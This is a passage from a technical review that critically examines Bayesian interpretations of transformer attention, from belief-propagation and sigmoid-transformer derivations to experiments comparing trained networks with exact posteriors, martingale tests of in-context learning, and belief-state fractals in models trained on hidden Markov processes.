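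Chedid makes the same correction for keys, with a query variance of $\sqrt{d_k}$. For keys with 64 components the variance is 8, so a key with a squared length of 96 needs a prior $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high as one with a squared length of 64. Nothing else in the model explains why longer keys should belong to more probable sources. If all keys have the same length, a uniform prior works.

The other assumption is that $\beta$ goes to zero, so the variance of each unit's values goes to infinity. The weights then no longer depend on the current estimate of $v$, and EM finishes in one round. The limit can change the most probable value considerably. Suppose that, given the query, two units have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and expected values 1 and −1. If each unit's values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the most probable value is very close to 1. With a standard deviation of 2 it is about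 0.26, and in the limit it is 0.2, the weighted average that attention computes. So attention finds the most probable value only when that value equals the mean. Chedid avoids the limit by deriving attention as the posterior mean instead.

### Belief propagation with precision weights

Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, derives attention from belief propagation. Each position has a continuous latent vector, and another latent variable represents a root cause of the whole text. Pairwise factors connect these variables, and the connections can vary by input. Fu uses max-product belief propagation, which estimates the most probable values instead of full posteriors.

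The log of a variable's belief is the sum of the logs of its incoming messages. Fu approximates each log-message by a quadratic function around its peak $\hat z_{ji}$, the value of variable $i$ that the message from $j$ favours most. If the quadratic curves equally in every direction, with curvature $a_{ji}$, the peak of the combined belief is

$$\hat z_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ji}\, \hat z_{ji}}{\sum_j a_{ji}}$$

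This is the usual way to combine measurements of different precision, and it has the form of attention if $a_{ji} = \exp(q_i^\top k_j)$ and $\hat z_{ji} = v_j$. Fu equates these quantities with those in an attention layer without deriving either equation from the graphical model, so the exponential in the softmax is an assumption.

Both equations are hard to reconcile with belief propagation. If the factors are Gaussian, the quadratic approximation is exact, but the curvature of a message then depends only on the factors, not on the current estimates. Attention weights depend on the current vectors, so this dependence has to come from the assumption that the connections vary with the input. An attention layer also sends the same value $v_j$ to every position, whereas in belief propagation the message from $j$ to $i$ leaves out what $i$ sent to $j$, so different recipients generally get different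 messages.

Fu adds that successive layers perform EM, with the change in parameters between layers acting as the maximisation step. But a maximisation step would fit the parameters to the current input, whereas a trained transformer uses the same parameters for every input. Fu takes this mismatch as a reason to design networks that generate their own parameters.

As evidence, Fu clustered the final-layer vectors of four language models by similarity. Words in compounds and set phrases joined first. The special token that some models use for classification joined last, which Fu interprets as the model recognising a root cause. However, the classification token is used differently from the word tokens, which could also explain why its vector differs from theirs. Fu leaves comparing the clusters with a known graphical model to future work.

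### A parser inside the layer

None of these derivations requires the connections to form a tree. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) describes ordinary attention as an average over one latent variable, the selected position, and replaces this variable with a conditional random field. One version selects segments of a sentence. Another does require a tree, because it contains a dependency parser in which every word has exactly one head and dependencies cannot cross.

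The parser layer outputs a weighted average of word vectors, like ordinary attention, but its weights are probabilities under a distribution over whole trees. The layer computes these probabilities exactly with the inside-outside algorithm. Its running time grows with the cube of sentence length, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square.

The two-word sentence "Dogs bark" shows the difference. Suppose each word's head can be either the other word, with a score of 2, or a root marker, with a score of 0. Ordinary softmax gives each word a probability of 0.88 of depending on the other. Together, these weights put a probability of 0.78 on the loop in which each word is the head of the other. A parser excludes this loop. If both words may attach to the root, three trees remain, and each word's probability of depending on the other falls to 0.47.

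If the score for "dogs" as the head of "bark" rises from 2 to 4, the probability that "bark" is the head of "dogs" falls from 0.47 to 0.12 in the parser layer. In an ordinary attention layer it stays at 0.88, because the weights for each position depend only on that position's own scores. A transformer could coordinate the choices over several layers, but a single attention layer can't compute a posterior over trees by softmax alone.

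The parser layers learned as part of larger networks, without annotated parses. Kim and colleagues found that structured attention did better than ordinary attention on tasks including machine translation and question answering. If ordinary attention already carried out inference over trees, building in a parser should have improved the results little. But their networks were mostly recurrent and had far fewer attention layers than a modern transformer.

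### Three theorems about sigmoid transformers

Greg Coppola's *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* makes much more general claims, which concern "sigmoid transformers", whose feed-forward layers use the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Coppola formalised the claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms it is given, but not that these describe a real transformer. The published code reportedly includes some claims about transformers among its axioms.

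According to the most general theorem, each layer of any sigmoid transformer performs one round of weighted belief propagation on an implicit graph, whatever its weights are. The positions are the variables, the attention weights define the connections, and the feed-forward parameters define the factors. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because it constructs the graph from the network's own weights so that the two computations coincide. Coppola answers the charge of triviality by arguing that the parts also correspond, with attention gathering the neighbours' beliefs and the feed-forward layer combining them.

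The feed-forward part of this match is weaker than it looks. Coppola's layer combines two beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ as

$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0) + w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(m) = \log\frac{m}{1-m}$$

An ordinary feed-forward layer does not take the logit of its inputs. The logit is defined only between 0 and 1, and the numbers in a residual stream often lie outside that range. Even with a sigmoid at both stages, an ordinary layer's output stays at least a fixed distance below 1, whereas the correct combination of two beliefs approaches 1 as those beliefs do. The theorem therefore applies to a layer with logits built in.

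Coppola also constructs weights that are meant to give exact posteriors on tree-shaped graphs. Two attention heads find a variable's neighbours by their index numbers and copy their beliefs, and the feed-forward layer combines them with $w_0 = w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$. Coppola appeals to the classical result that belief propagation is exact on trees, but the paper's update copies each neighbour's whole belief, including whatever that neighbour had received from the variable being updated.

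If three variables form a chain whose links pass beliefs on unchanged, and the variable at one end starts at 0.9 and the others at 0.5, the correct posterior is 0.9 for all three. Under the paper's update, the middle variable's belief goes to 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.988. By the third round, its own earlier belief has come back from both sides and been counted twice, so the classical guarantee doesn't cover this procedure.

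Conversely, by the uniqueness theorem, a sigmoid transformer that gives exact posteriors for all inputs must have the constructed weights. For the feed-forward layer, the correct log-odds for two independent pieces of evidence are $\mathrm{logit}(m_0) + \mathrm{logit}(m_1)$. When both beliefs are 0.5, both logits are zero, so $b$ must be 0. Varying one belief at a time then shows that $w_0$ and $w_1$ must be 1. This argument fixes only three numbers in a formula that already has the right form.

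The query and key matrices cannot be unique, because doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every score the same. Attention also cannot copy from exactly one position when the scores are finite, since softmax gives every position some weight.

Coppola's training experiment used 20,000 random graphs, each with two yes-or-no variables and one factor. A standard transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to predict the posteriors with an average error of 0.00075. In a graph this small, each posterior is the sum of two entries in the factor's table divided by the sum of all four, so the task requires no message passing. The network used ReLU rather than a sigmoid, and Coppola concedes that it may not follow the steps of belief propagation internally. The tests on graphs with loops ran belief propagation without a transformer.

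### Theorems with explicit conditions

Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, covers networks of any width and depth but adds a condition. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the prior, $\ell(x \mid \theta)$ the likelihood, $p(x)$ the resulting probability of the data, and $u(\theta \mid x)$ the distribution that the network's update assigns to the latent variable. In the case of discrete variables, the condition is

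$$p(x)\,u(\theta \mid x) = \pi(\theta)\,\ell(x \mid \theta)$$

Dividing both sides by $p(x)$ gives Bayes' rule, so $u$ is the posterior wherever $p(x)$ is not zero. The theorem is correct, and it would also hold for a recurrent network or a lookup table. Yang calls the condition the only substantive assumption and says that whether any trained transformer satisfies it is an empirical question.

In the formal model, Yang also chains together the query, key and value step, attention and the feed-forward layer to form the *likelihood*, which goes from the latent variable to the output. The update that goes back to the latent variable is a separate component, and Yang does not define it as something attention computes. So even if the condition held, the abstract's claim that the forward pass is the Bayesian update would not follow.

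*Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves a narrower but more informative theorem. It assumes a latent variable with finitely many possible values and observations from an exponential family. In these families, the log-likelihood is a dot product between features of the observation and parameters of the latent class, plus terms that each depend on only one of the two. One attention head can therefore compute the exact posterior.

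For example, suppose a count $x$ comes from a Poisson distribution with a mean of either 2 or 5, and both have equal prior probability. The score for a mean of $\lambda$ is $x \log\lambda - \lambda$, which is the dot product of a query $(x, 1)$ and a key $(\log\lambda, -\lambda)$. For a count of 3, the softmax of the two scores gives the correct posterior probabilities, 0.56 for a mean of 2 and 0.44 for a mean of 5.

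The paper also shows when a single fixed measure of distance between observations is enough for this kind of inference, as it is in Gaussian-like cases. With Poisson counts, the difference between 2 and 3 matters more than the difference between 102 and 103, so the right measure changes with the size of the counts. Several attention heads can approximate this changing measure, each covering part of the range.

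These results show what attention can represent, but in a setting quite different from a language model. The Poisson example needs one key for each possible value of the latent variable, whereas a language model has one key for each token. The paper limits its exact theorems to finite latent classes and describes its predictions for larger trained models as "testable, not universal".

### Why the formula cannot choose between models

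Singh and Buckley's interpretation of attention scores as log-probabilities applies even to an untrained network, and so does Coppola's most general theorem. Because both results hold whether or not a network has learned the structure of its data, neither is evidence for or against such learning.

The number of derivations is a separate problem. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) gives another, in which the latent variable underlies the whole sequence. Here, attention estimates the average value at positions whose keys resemble the query, and the weights measure similarity. For unit vectors, the estimate converges to the output of a mechanism derived from the latent posterior as the sequence length goes to infinity.

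The table shows how each model would interpret a weight of 0.6 on "watched" for the query at "with".

| Derivation | What is latent | Meaning of the weight of 0.6 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tu | Every word's label and head | Approximate probability that "watched" is the head | No messages from dependents |
| Singh and Buckley | One connection per position | Exact probability of a connection to "watched" | Observed vectors, independent connections |
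| Movellan and Gabbur | The memory unit responsible for the query | Probability that the unit at "watched" is responsible | Prior that depends on length, infinitely variable values |
| Fu | A continuous vector at each position | Share of the total precision | Exponential weights put in by hand |
| *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* | One variable behind the whole sequence | Similarity of the key to the query | Vectors of length one, very long sequences |

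Some of these models are compatible. For example, Singh and Buckley treat the mixture of Gaussians as a special case of their framework. Others contradict each other. Suppose again that two positions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 1 and −1, so that the attention output is 0.2. If the weights are probabilities of a single connection, the true value is either 1 or −1, and 0.2 is only their weighted average. In Fu's model, both positions provide imprecise measurements of the same quantity, and 0.2 is its most probable value. The layer computes the same number either way, so its formula cannot be evidence for one model over the other.

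The sum of the exponentiated scores, by which softmax divides, also has different meanings in these models. In the Gaussian mixture, a larger sum means that the query was more probable, for queries of a given length, whereas in Fu's model it means that the estimate is more precise. The division removes this information from the output, so the formula cannot be used to choose between these interpretations either.

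### Designs and predictions

A derivation can be useful even if others lead to the same formula, because changing parts of the model can suggest new kinds of attention. Singh and Buckley design one that follows two connections in a row by replacing the attention matrix $P$ with $P + P^2$. They tested it on an artificial task in which the answer depended on two positions, one of which could be found only through the other. It performed nearly as well as two ordinary layers with the parameters of only one, while one ordinary layer failed. In another of their designs, the prior favours nearby positions and the search widens only as far as the input requires, which saved computation when the relevant position was usually close.

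*Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (2025) adds one step of belief propagation after ordinary attention, to stop small models from concentrating their attention on a few tokens. The step multiplies each token's weight by one factor for every row of the attention matrix. When the interaction parameter is positive, rows that already give the token a high weight contribute smaller factors, so attention spreads out. The method is based on the assumption that ordinary attention lacks this step, so good results would not be evidence that ordinary transformers perform belief propagation.

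Predictions about trained networks are more relevant, and researchers can make them once a derivation names a latent variable that exists in the data. The Fisher geometry paper predicts that, for Gaussian noise, the similarity measure that attention learns should match the structure of the noise, and it did in the paper's synthetic experiments. There is no reason to expect this match in a randomly initialised network. Coppola's uniqueness theorem could also give a testable prediction for a network that met its premises, since researchers could check whether the required feed-forward weights are present.

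Duranthon et al. (2026), in *Statistical Advantage of SoftMax Attention*, study a task in which the answer depends on a single token at a hidden position. With unlimited data, softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error, while linear attention, which omits the softmax, cannot. Duranthon et al. prove that softmax attention reaches this minimum when its attention weights equal the posterior over the hidden position. This requires the keys to pick out the direction in the token vectors that carries evidence about the position, so most parameter settings would fail. With finite training data, softmax attention no longer reaches the minimum but still consistently outperforms linear attention.

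## Comparing a model's predictions with exact posteriors

When researchers generate the training data themselves, they can calculate the exact posterior and compare a trained network's predictions with it. Small transformers' predictions match the posterior very closely on several tasks, as one would expect of any network that had learned those tasks well.

### Why good predictions look Bayesian

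Suppose that the next symbol $y$ has a true probability $p(y \mid c)$ after a context $c$, and a network gives it the probability $q(y \mid c)$. The expected cross-entropy for this context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log q(y \mid c) = -\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log p(y \mid c) + \sum_y p(y \mid c)\log\frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}$$

The first part is the entropy of $p$, which the network cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when $q$ equals $p$. If a latent variable $\theta$ lies behind the data, the rules of probability give

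$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid c)\,p(y \mid \theta, c)$$

which is the posterior predictive.

This proof does not refer to the design of the network. In "Maria watched the man with binoculars", the reader's model gave "binoculars" a probability of 0.025 as the next word. A network trained on sentences from that model would learn the same figure because "binoculars" came next in 2.5% of cases, even if the network did not represent the possible heads.

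The proof describes the best possible network, which training may not find. It also covers only contexts that can occur in training, so a match on other contexts, such as longer sequences, is more informative.

### Four tasks with known answers

Agarwal and colleagues call their artificial tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In the bijection task, a transformer with six layers and 2.67 million parameters must infer a hidden one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols. When $m$ partners remain unused, each has probability $1/m$, so the correct prediction has an entropy of $\log_2 m$ bits. This entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the first prediction to 1 bit at the nineteenth and last.

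The next task uses *hidden Markov models* (HMMs), random processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. There are five states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a new HMM and begins with a header that encodes its probabilities, so the network only has to work out the current state. The *forward algorithm* calculates the exact posterior one observation at a time:

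$$f_t(k) \propto E_k(o_t) \sum_j f_{t-1}(j)\,T_{jk}$$

Here $f_t(k)$ is the probability of state $k$ after $t$ observations, $T_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $k$, and $E_k(o_t)$ is the probability that state $k$ emits the latest symbol, $o_t$. The sum predicts the new state from the previous posterior, and the factor in front adjusts that prediction for the latest symbol. The transformer for this task had nine layers and 2.68 million parameters.

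In the regression task, a four-layer transformer with 857,000 parameters learns a linear relationship from examples in its context. In the recall task, the network reads a list of cues and their targets and must return the target for one of the cues.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior. It was 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections and 0.000075 bits on HMM sequences of the training length. A match in entropy is not sufficient for correct Bayesian inference, although they treat it as necessary and sufficient. For example, a prediction of 0.6 for "watched" and 0.4 for "man" has the same entropy as a prediction of 0.4 for "watched" and 0.6 for "man".

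KL divergence would reveal such a mistake, and it was also small: $8.2 \times 10^{-4}$ nats for new inputs in the bijection task and $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ nats in the HMM task (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the regression task it was 0.034 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the HMM task's KL divergence allows a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) of at most 0.0074, but the paper gives 0.018. One of the two HMM figures must be wrong, or they describe different data. Even a distance of 0.018 would be a close match.

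### What the HMM transformer learned to predict

The paper describes the HMM training in two ways. According to its theoretical section, the network predicts the next observed symbol, but according to its description of the data, the network is trained with supervision to predict $p(s_t \mid o_{1:t})$, the posterior over the hidden state. There are five states and five symbols, so the size of the output does not show which target was used.

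Agarwal and colleagues almost certainly trained the network on the hidden states or their exact posteriors, because their evaluation fits only the supervised account. They compare the entropy of the network's output with the entropy of the posterior over states, which usually differs from the entropy of a prediction about symbols. If the state were certain but could emit each of the five symbols with equal probability, the entropy would be 0 bits for the state and 2.32 bits for the symbol. A network trained to predict symbols could not match the state entropy to within 0.000075 bits.

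This makes the match less surprising. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to reproduce the forward algorithm's answers when training supplies information about the hidden states. A language model, however, has to learn grammar from the words alone.

The test on longer sequences is better evidence for a general procedure, because the cross-entropy proof does not cover it. After training on sequences of 20 observations, the network had an average error of 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.0288 bits on sequences of 50. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the error rises smoothly, without a jump at position 20, and conclude that the network applies the same update at every position. The error at 50 is almost 400 times the error at 20, so the update isn't exact, but the error is small compared with the maximum entropy of 2.32 bits.

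A version trained without attention in the top two layers did fairly well at the training length, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error was 1.79 bits at 50 observations. This transformer design therefore needs attention in those layers to handle long sequences.

In another test, randomly relabelling the hidden states did not change the error. This was expected, because the training HMMs came from a distribution that treats all states alike, so a relabelled HMM is still the kind the network was trained on.

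### Networks without attention

The same study compared transformers with Mamba, an LSTM and a plain feed-forward network. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a summary of fixed size. Mamba's rule for updating the summary depends on the current input. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, also keeps a running summary. The feed-forward network has neither attention nor recurrence.

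| Network | Bijection: entropy error (bits) | HMM: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The transformer, Mamba and the LSTM all did well on the bijection task. A network can match the exact posterior on this task by ruling out outputs that have already appeared, which it can track with just 20 yes-or-no records.

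The feed-forward network is a weak comparison. A network that ignored the context and gave all 20 symbols equal probability would have an average error of only about 1.1 bits on sequences without repeated inputs, so an error of 1.85 bits suggests that something else went wrong. The paper also describes this network inconsistently, once as receiving the entire context and once as processing each position separately, in which case it could not have used the earlier pairs.

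Mamba's result on the HMM task means that accurate filtering, the step-by-step tracking of a hidden state, does not require attention. It is less clear whether Mamba filters better than a transformer, because the transformer in the table has about 650 times the error of the one that reached 0.000075 bits. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they optimised the more accurate transformer for the task and used a smaller one for the comparison, but the sizes they report are nearly the same, at 2.68 million and 2.7 million parameters. Training details evidently matter a great deal, including for the LSTM, and they explicitly limit their finding that it fails to their own training protocol.

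Attention has its clearest advantage in recall. Mamba needed 2.5 times as many training epochs as the transformer and still made some mistakes, while the LSTM scored no better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues count retrieval by content as one of three basic operations of inference, along with accumulating evidence and updating beliefs as a hidden state changes. But each cue in the recall task has a single correct target, so no uncertainty remains once the cue appears. The advantage is therefore in looking up information, which is useful for inference but is not itself probabilistic.

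In a companion paper, Agarwal (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, analyses how cross-entropy training changes attention scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,u_i^\top (v_j - z_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $z_i$. Training therefore raises the score of a position whose value would reduce the loss more than the current average does. The paper conjectures that similar dynamics occur in any network that routes information by content, including Mamba. If so, attention is only one of several designs that lead to Bayesian predictions.

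### Signs of inference inside the transformers

Removing any single layer of the bijection transformer raised its error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. However, the error started at only 0.003 bits, so a tenfold increase would bring it to only 0.03 bits. Removing a part can show that the network relies on it, but not what that part computes.

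Agarwal and colleagues propose that the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis. In the bijection transformer, the average absolute cosine similarity between different keys was 0.052, which they compare with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. That baseline appears to be too high, because the expected value for random vectors in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.058 when $d$ is 192. The keys are therefore only slightly closer to orthogonal than random vectors would be. In the HMM transformer, which has 256 dimensions, the measured similarity was 0.061, higher than the 0.050 given by the formula.

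They also found that, late in training, the attention outputs in the bijection task lay along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. In that task, the entropy for a new input depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, and therefore on the input's position in the sequence. A network that tracked only position could produce the same curve.

To locate the update, Agarwal and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple predictors that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. Feed-forward layers did the most to make posterior entropy readable by the probes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these layers perform most of the numerical update, while attention retrieves the information needed for it, much as in Coppola's construction. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the attention weights are a posterior.

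*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), by the same team, reports similar patterns in ordinary language models. The average similarity between keys was 0.034 to 0.051 in most layers of Phi-2, 0.11 to 0.13 in most layers of Pythia-410M and 0.15 to 0.18 in Llama 3.2 1B. The entropy of the attention weights fell by 86% in Phi-2, 82% in Pythia-410M and 31% in Llama 3.2 1B. However, there is no exact posterior to compare these models' predictions with, and nearly orthogonal keys could simply help a network tell tokens apart.

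### When training misses the Bayesian answer

The predictions that minimize cross-entropy are Bayesian on every task, but trained transformers do not always come close to them. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a network can infer which *class* of rule produced its data. In half of the sequences, the rule was a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15. In the other half, it was an arbitrary bijection of the numbers 0 to 15.

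A single input-output pair fits both classes equally well. If the function is a rotation, that pair determines the size of the rotation, so the next output is certain. If the function is an arbitrary bijection, the same output has a probability of 1/15. A second pair that fits the rotation therefore raises the probability of the rotation class from 0.5 to 15/16, or about 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.995.

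When each token always stood for the same number, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million reached 0.005. Dalal and colleagues then shuffled the labels for every sequence and gave the mapping in a header. This left the exact posterior over classes unchanged, but the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a model with 316 million parameters only reduced it to 1.17. Removing the header made no difference in a smaller model, so that model had not learned to use it.

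Shuffling the labels once and keeping them fixed for all sequences reduced the error to 0.009 bits. The network could therefore learn arithmetic on arbitrary symbols as long as their meaning was stable. A separate transformer learned to decode the header perfectly, but another that had to decode it and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time (chance was 6.25%).

Rules that require no arithmetic were much easier. In an *involution*, symbols are paired and each maps to its partner, so a network can detect the rule by checking whether "A gives B" is followed by "B gives A". The error on involutions was 0.009 bits even when the labels changed every time. The transformers also learned to distinguish involutions from rules that move symbols around in groups of three, although a single well-chosen observation can tell the two apart.

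The networks seem to learn a computation specific to each task, and its output is Bayesian if training succeeds. These results count against the idea that transformers learn a general inference procedure and apply it to whatever structure the data has.

Dalal and colleagues also gave such tasks to leading language models. The models' predictions moved in the right direction as evidence came in, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the network trained on the tasks. This ratio is rough, because the measurements used small samples and only the five most probable tokens.

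### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a latent concept that the examples share. In the usual notation, with a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a concept $c$, the prediction is

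$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and describes several successors, including one that treats the concept as a topic. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian interpretation to large models and extends it to activation steering, in which researchers edit a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour.

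Xie and colleagues tested their account on a small artificial dataset, where both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in context. LSTMs don't use attention, so this behaviour, like HMM filtering, does not depend on it.

Without restrictions on $c$, the formula for $p(y \mid x)$ fits every possible predictor, because the "concept" can be the answer itself. Researchers also cannot check a language model against the exact posterior for ordinary text, because nobody knows the data-generating model. They can still check whether the language model's predictions are coherent with one another in the way a particular kind of Bayesian model requires.

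### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models on prompts whose examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The order of such examples carries no information, a property called *exchangeability*. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor treats an unlimited series of examples as exchangeable if and only if its predictions match those of a Bayesian model in which the examples are independent given some latent variable.

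Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*. Given the same $n$ observations, a model must make the same prediction for the next example as for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

Imagined data should not change an observer's beliefs on average. For example, suppose a coin has come up heads 15 times in 50 tosses. With a uniform prior over its bias, the probability of heads on the next toss is 16/52, or about 0.308. If the observer imagines that toss and updates on it, the probability of heads on the following toss becomes 17/53 after heads and 16/53 after tails. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails on the imagined toss, is again 0.308.

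Falck and colleagues let language models generate continuations and checked three consequences:

- The average generated value must stay the same along the continuation. In the Gaussian task, they checked the average square as well.
- A generated value must be related as strongly to distant later values as to the one right after it. A model that tended to repeat its latest output would fail.
- Uncertainty about the latent variable must shrink at the right rate as the prompt grows. With four times as many examples, the spread of the estimates should roughly halve.

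They tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all of which are far behind current models. To pass a check, a result had to fall within the 95% interval of a reference Bayesian model. When the prompt contained 50 coin tosses and the models generated 25 more, most models passed the first two checks, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100 tosses. When the prompt contained 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution and the models generated 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

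Uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few examples. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their criterion shows that the violations were larger than chance would explain, but it does not measure how large the violations are in practical terms. The interval narrows as researchers generate more continuations, so even a small bias will eventually fall outside it.

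Falck and colleagues acknowledge that errors also have more opportunity to build up in long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step would do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the coin task. The cross-entropy argument covers only training to predict text, so it gives no reason to expect Bayesian predictions after tuning for a different goal.

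A more basic objection is that a Bayesian model need not treat examples as exchangeable. Ordinary text is full of trends, repetitions and changes of subject, so a Bayesian predictor of text should allow for a pattern in a list of numbers. It could then follow Bayes' rule exactly and still fail the martingale test. Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference, yet in their experiments it was affected by the order of the examples. Still, 50 or 100 patternless examples should make most such patterns improbable, so this objection explains small violations better than large ones.

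### Recovering a posterior from generated data

A newer method infers a network's implicit posterior from the continuations the network generates. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, argue that comparing predictions is not enough because different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. But if each imagines a hundred tosses of the coin, the first will get heads about half the time, while the second will get all heads or all tails.

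Aswadi and colleagues sampled many continuations of the same prompt from a transformer and estimated the latent variable from each completed sequence. The distribution of these estimates approximates the network's posterior, or its prior if the prompt is empty. They first trained a transformer on coin tosses with a uniform prior over the bias. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact posterior.

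They then studied urn draws, linear regression and Markov chains, limiting the number of different tasks in training. With four or eight tasks, the recovered prior matched that short list, and so did the posterior on prompts like those used in training. As the number of tasks grew, the posterior moved towards the one for the general distribution from which they had drawn the tasks. Minimizing cross-entropy still requires the exact list as the prior, so these networks had in effect adopted a different prior from the one in their training data. In the urn experiment, comparing predictions did not reveal this shift at the prompt length they tested.

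On regression prompts from outside the training distribution, the recovered posterior matched neither the list nor the general distribution. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network had a different posterior or their method failed. The method is valid only if the network's continuations become exchangeable in the long run, and the martingale property is one condition that would guarantee this. Other researchers have tested a weaker version of the property on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, but the tests need so many samples that the results are inconclusive. It is also unknown whether the method works for language models.

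The method uses only a network's outputs, so it does not show whether the network represents the posterior internally. In a talk abstract, Wei (2025) describes a transformer trained this way as "Bayesian by construction, even though it never explicitly represents a posterior". Separate experiments are needed to test whether its activations nevertheless encode one.

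## Looking for belief states inside models trained on hidden Markov processes

The simplest way to test whether a transformer's activations encode a posterior is to train it on a process whose posterior is easy to calculate. For a hidden Markov model, this posterior is the *belief state*, the probability that the process is currently in each hidden state. Agarwal and colleagues almost certainly gave their HMM transformer information about the hidden states during training. The small transformers in the belief-state experiments are trained only to predict the next token, so any belief state they encode was learned without that information.

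### The Mess3 process

Most of these experiments use Mess3, a family of HMMs with three hidden states and three tokens, both numbered 0 to 2. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting state emits the token of the same number with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the process stays in its current state 70% of the time, and state 0 emits token 0 60% of the time.

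Before any tokens arrive, the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is the *stationary distribution*, the share of time that the process spends in each state in the long run. Suppose that the current probability of state 0 is $p$ and the next token is 0. Allowing for a possible move changes $p$ to $q$, and the evidence from the token then changes $q$ to $p'$:

$$q = 0.15 + 0.55\,p, \qquad p' = \frac{0.6\,q}{0.6\,q + 0.2\,(1-q)}$$

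The probability of state 0 is 0.600 after one 0, 0.735 after two and 0.788 after three. It levels off at 0.818 instead of approaching 1 because the process could always have just moved to another state.

The three probabilities add up to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one of the states. Each token has its own map, which sends the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Applying these maps repeatedly produces copies within copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal. This is a useful prediction to test because a network is unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern by accident.

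### Finding the fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made the first such test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$. The model had four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They recorded the residual stream after the last layer for every possible input and used linear regression to predict the exact belief state from it. The predicted points formed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

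A regression with 64 input variables can find meaningless patterns, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the network's prediction error. A regression fitted to 20% of the network's inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

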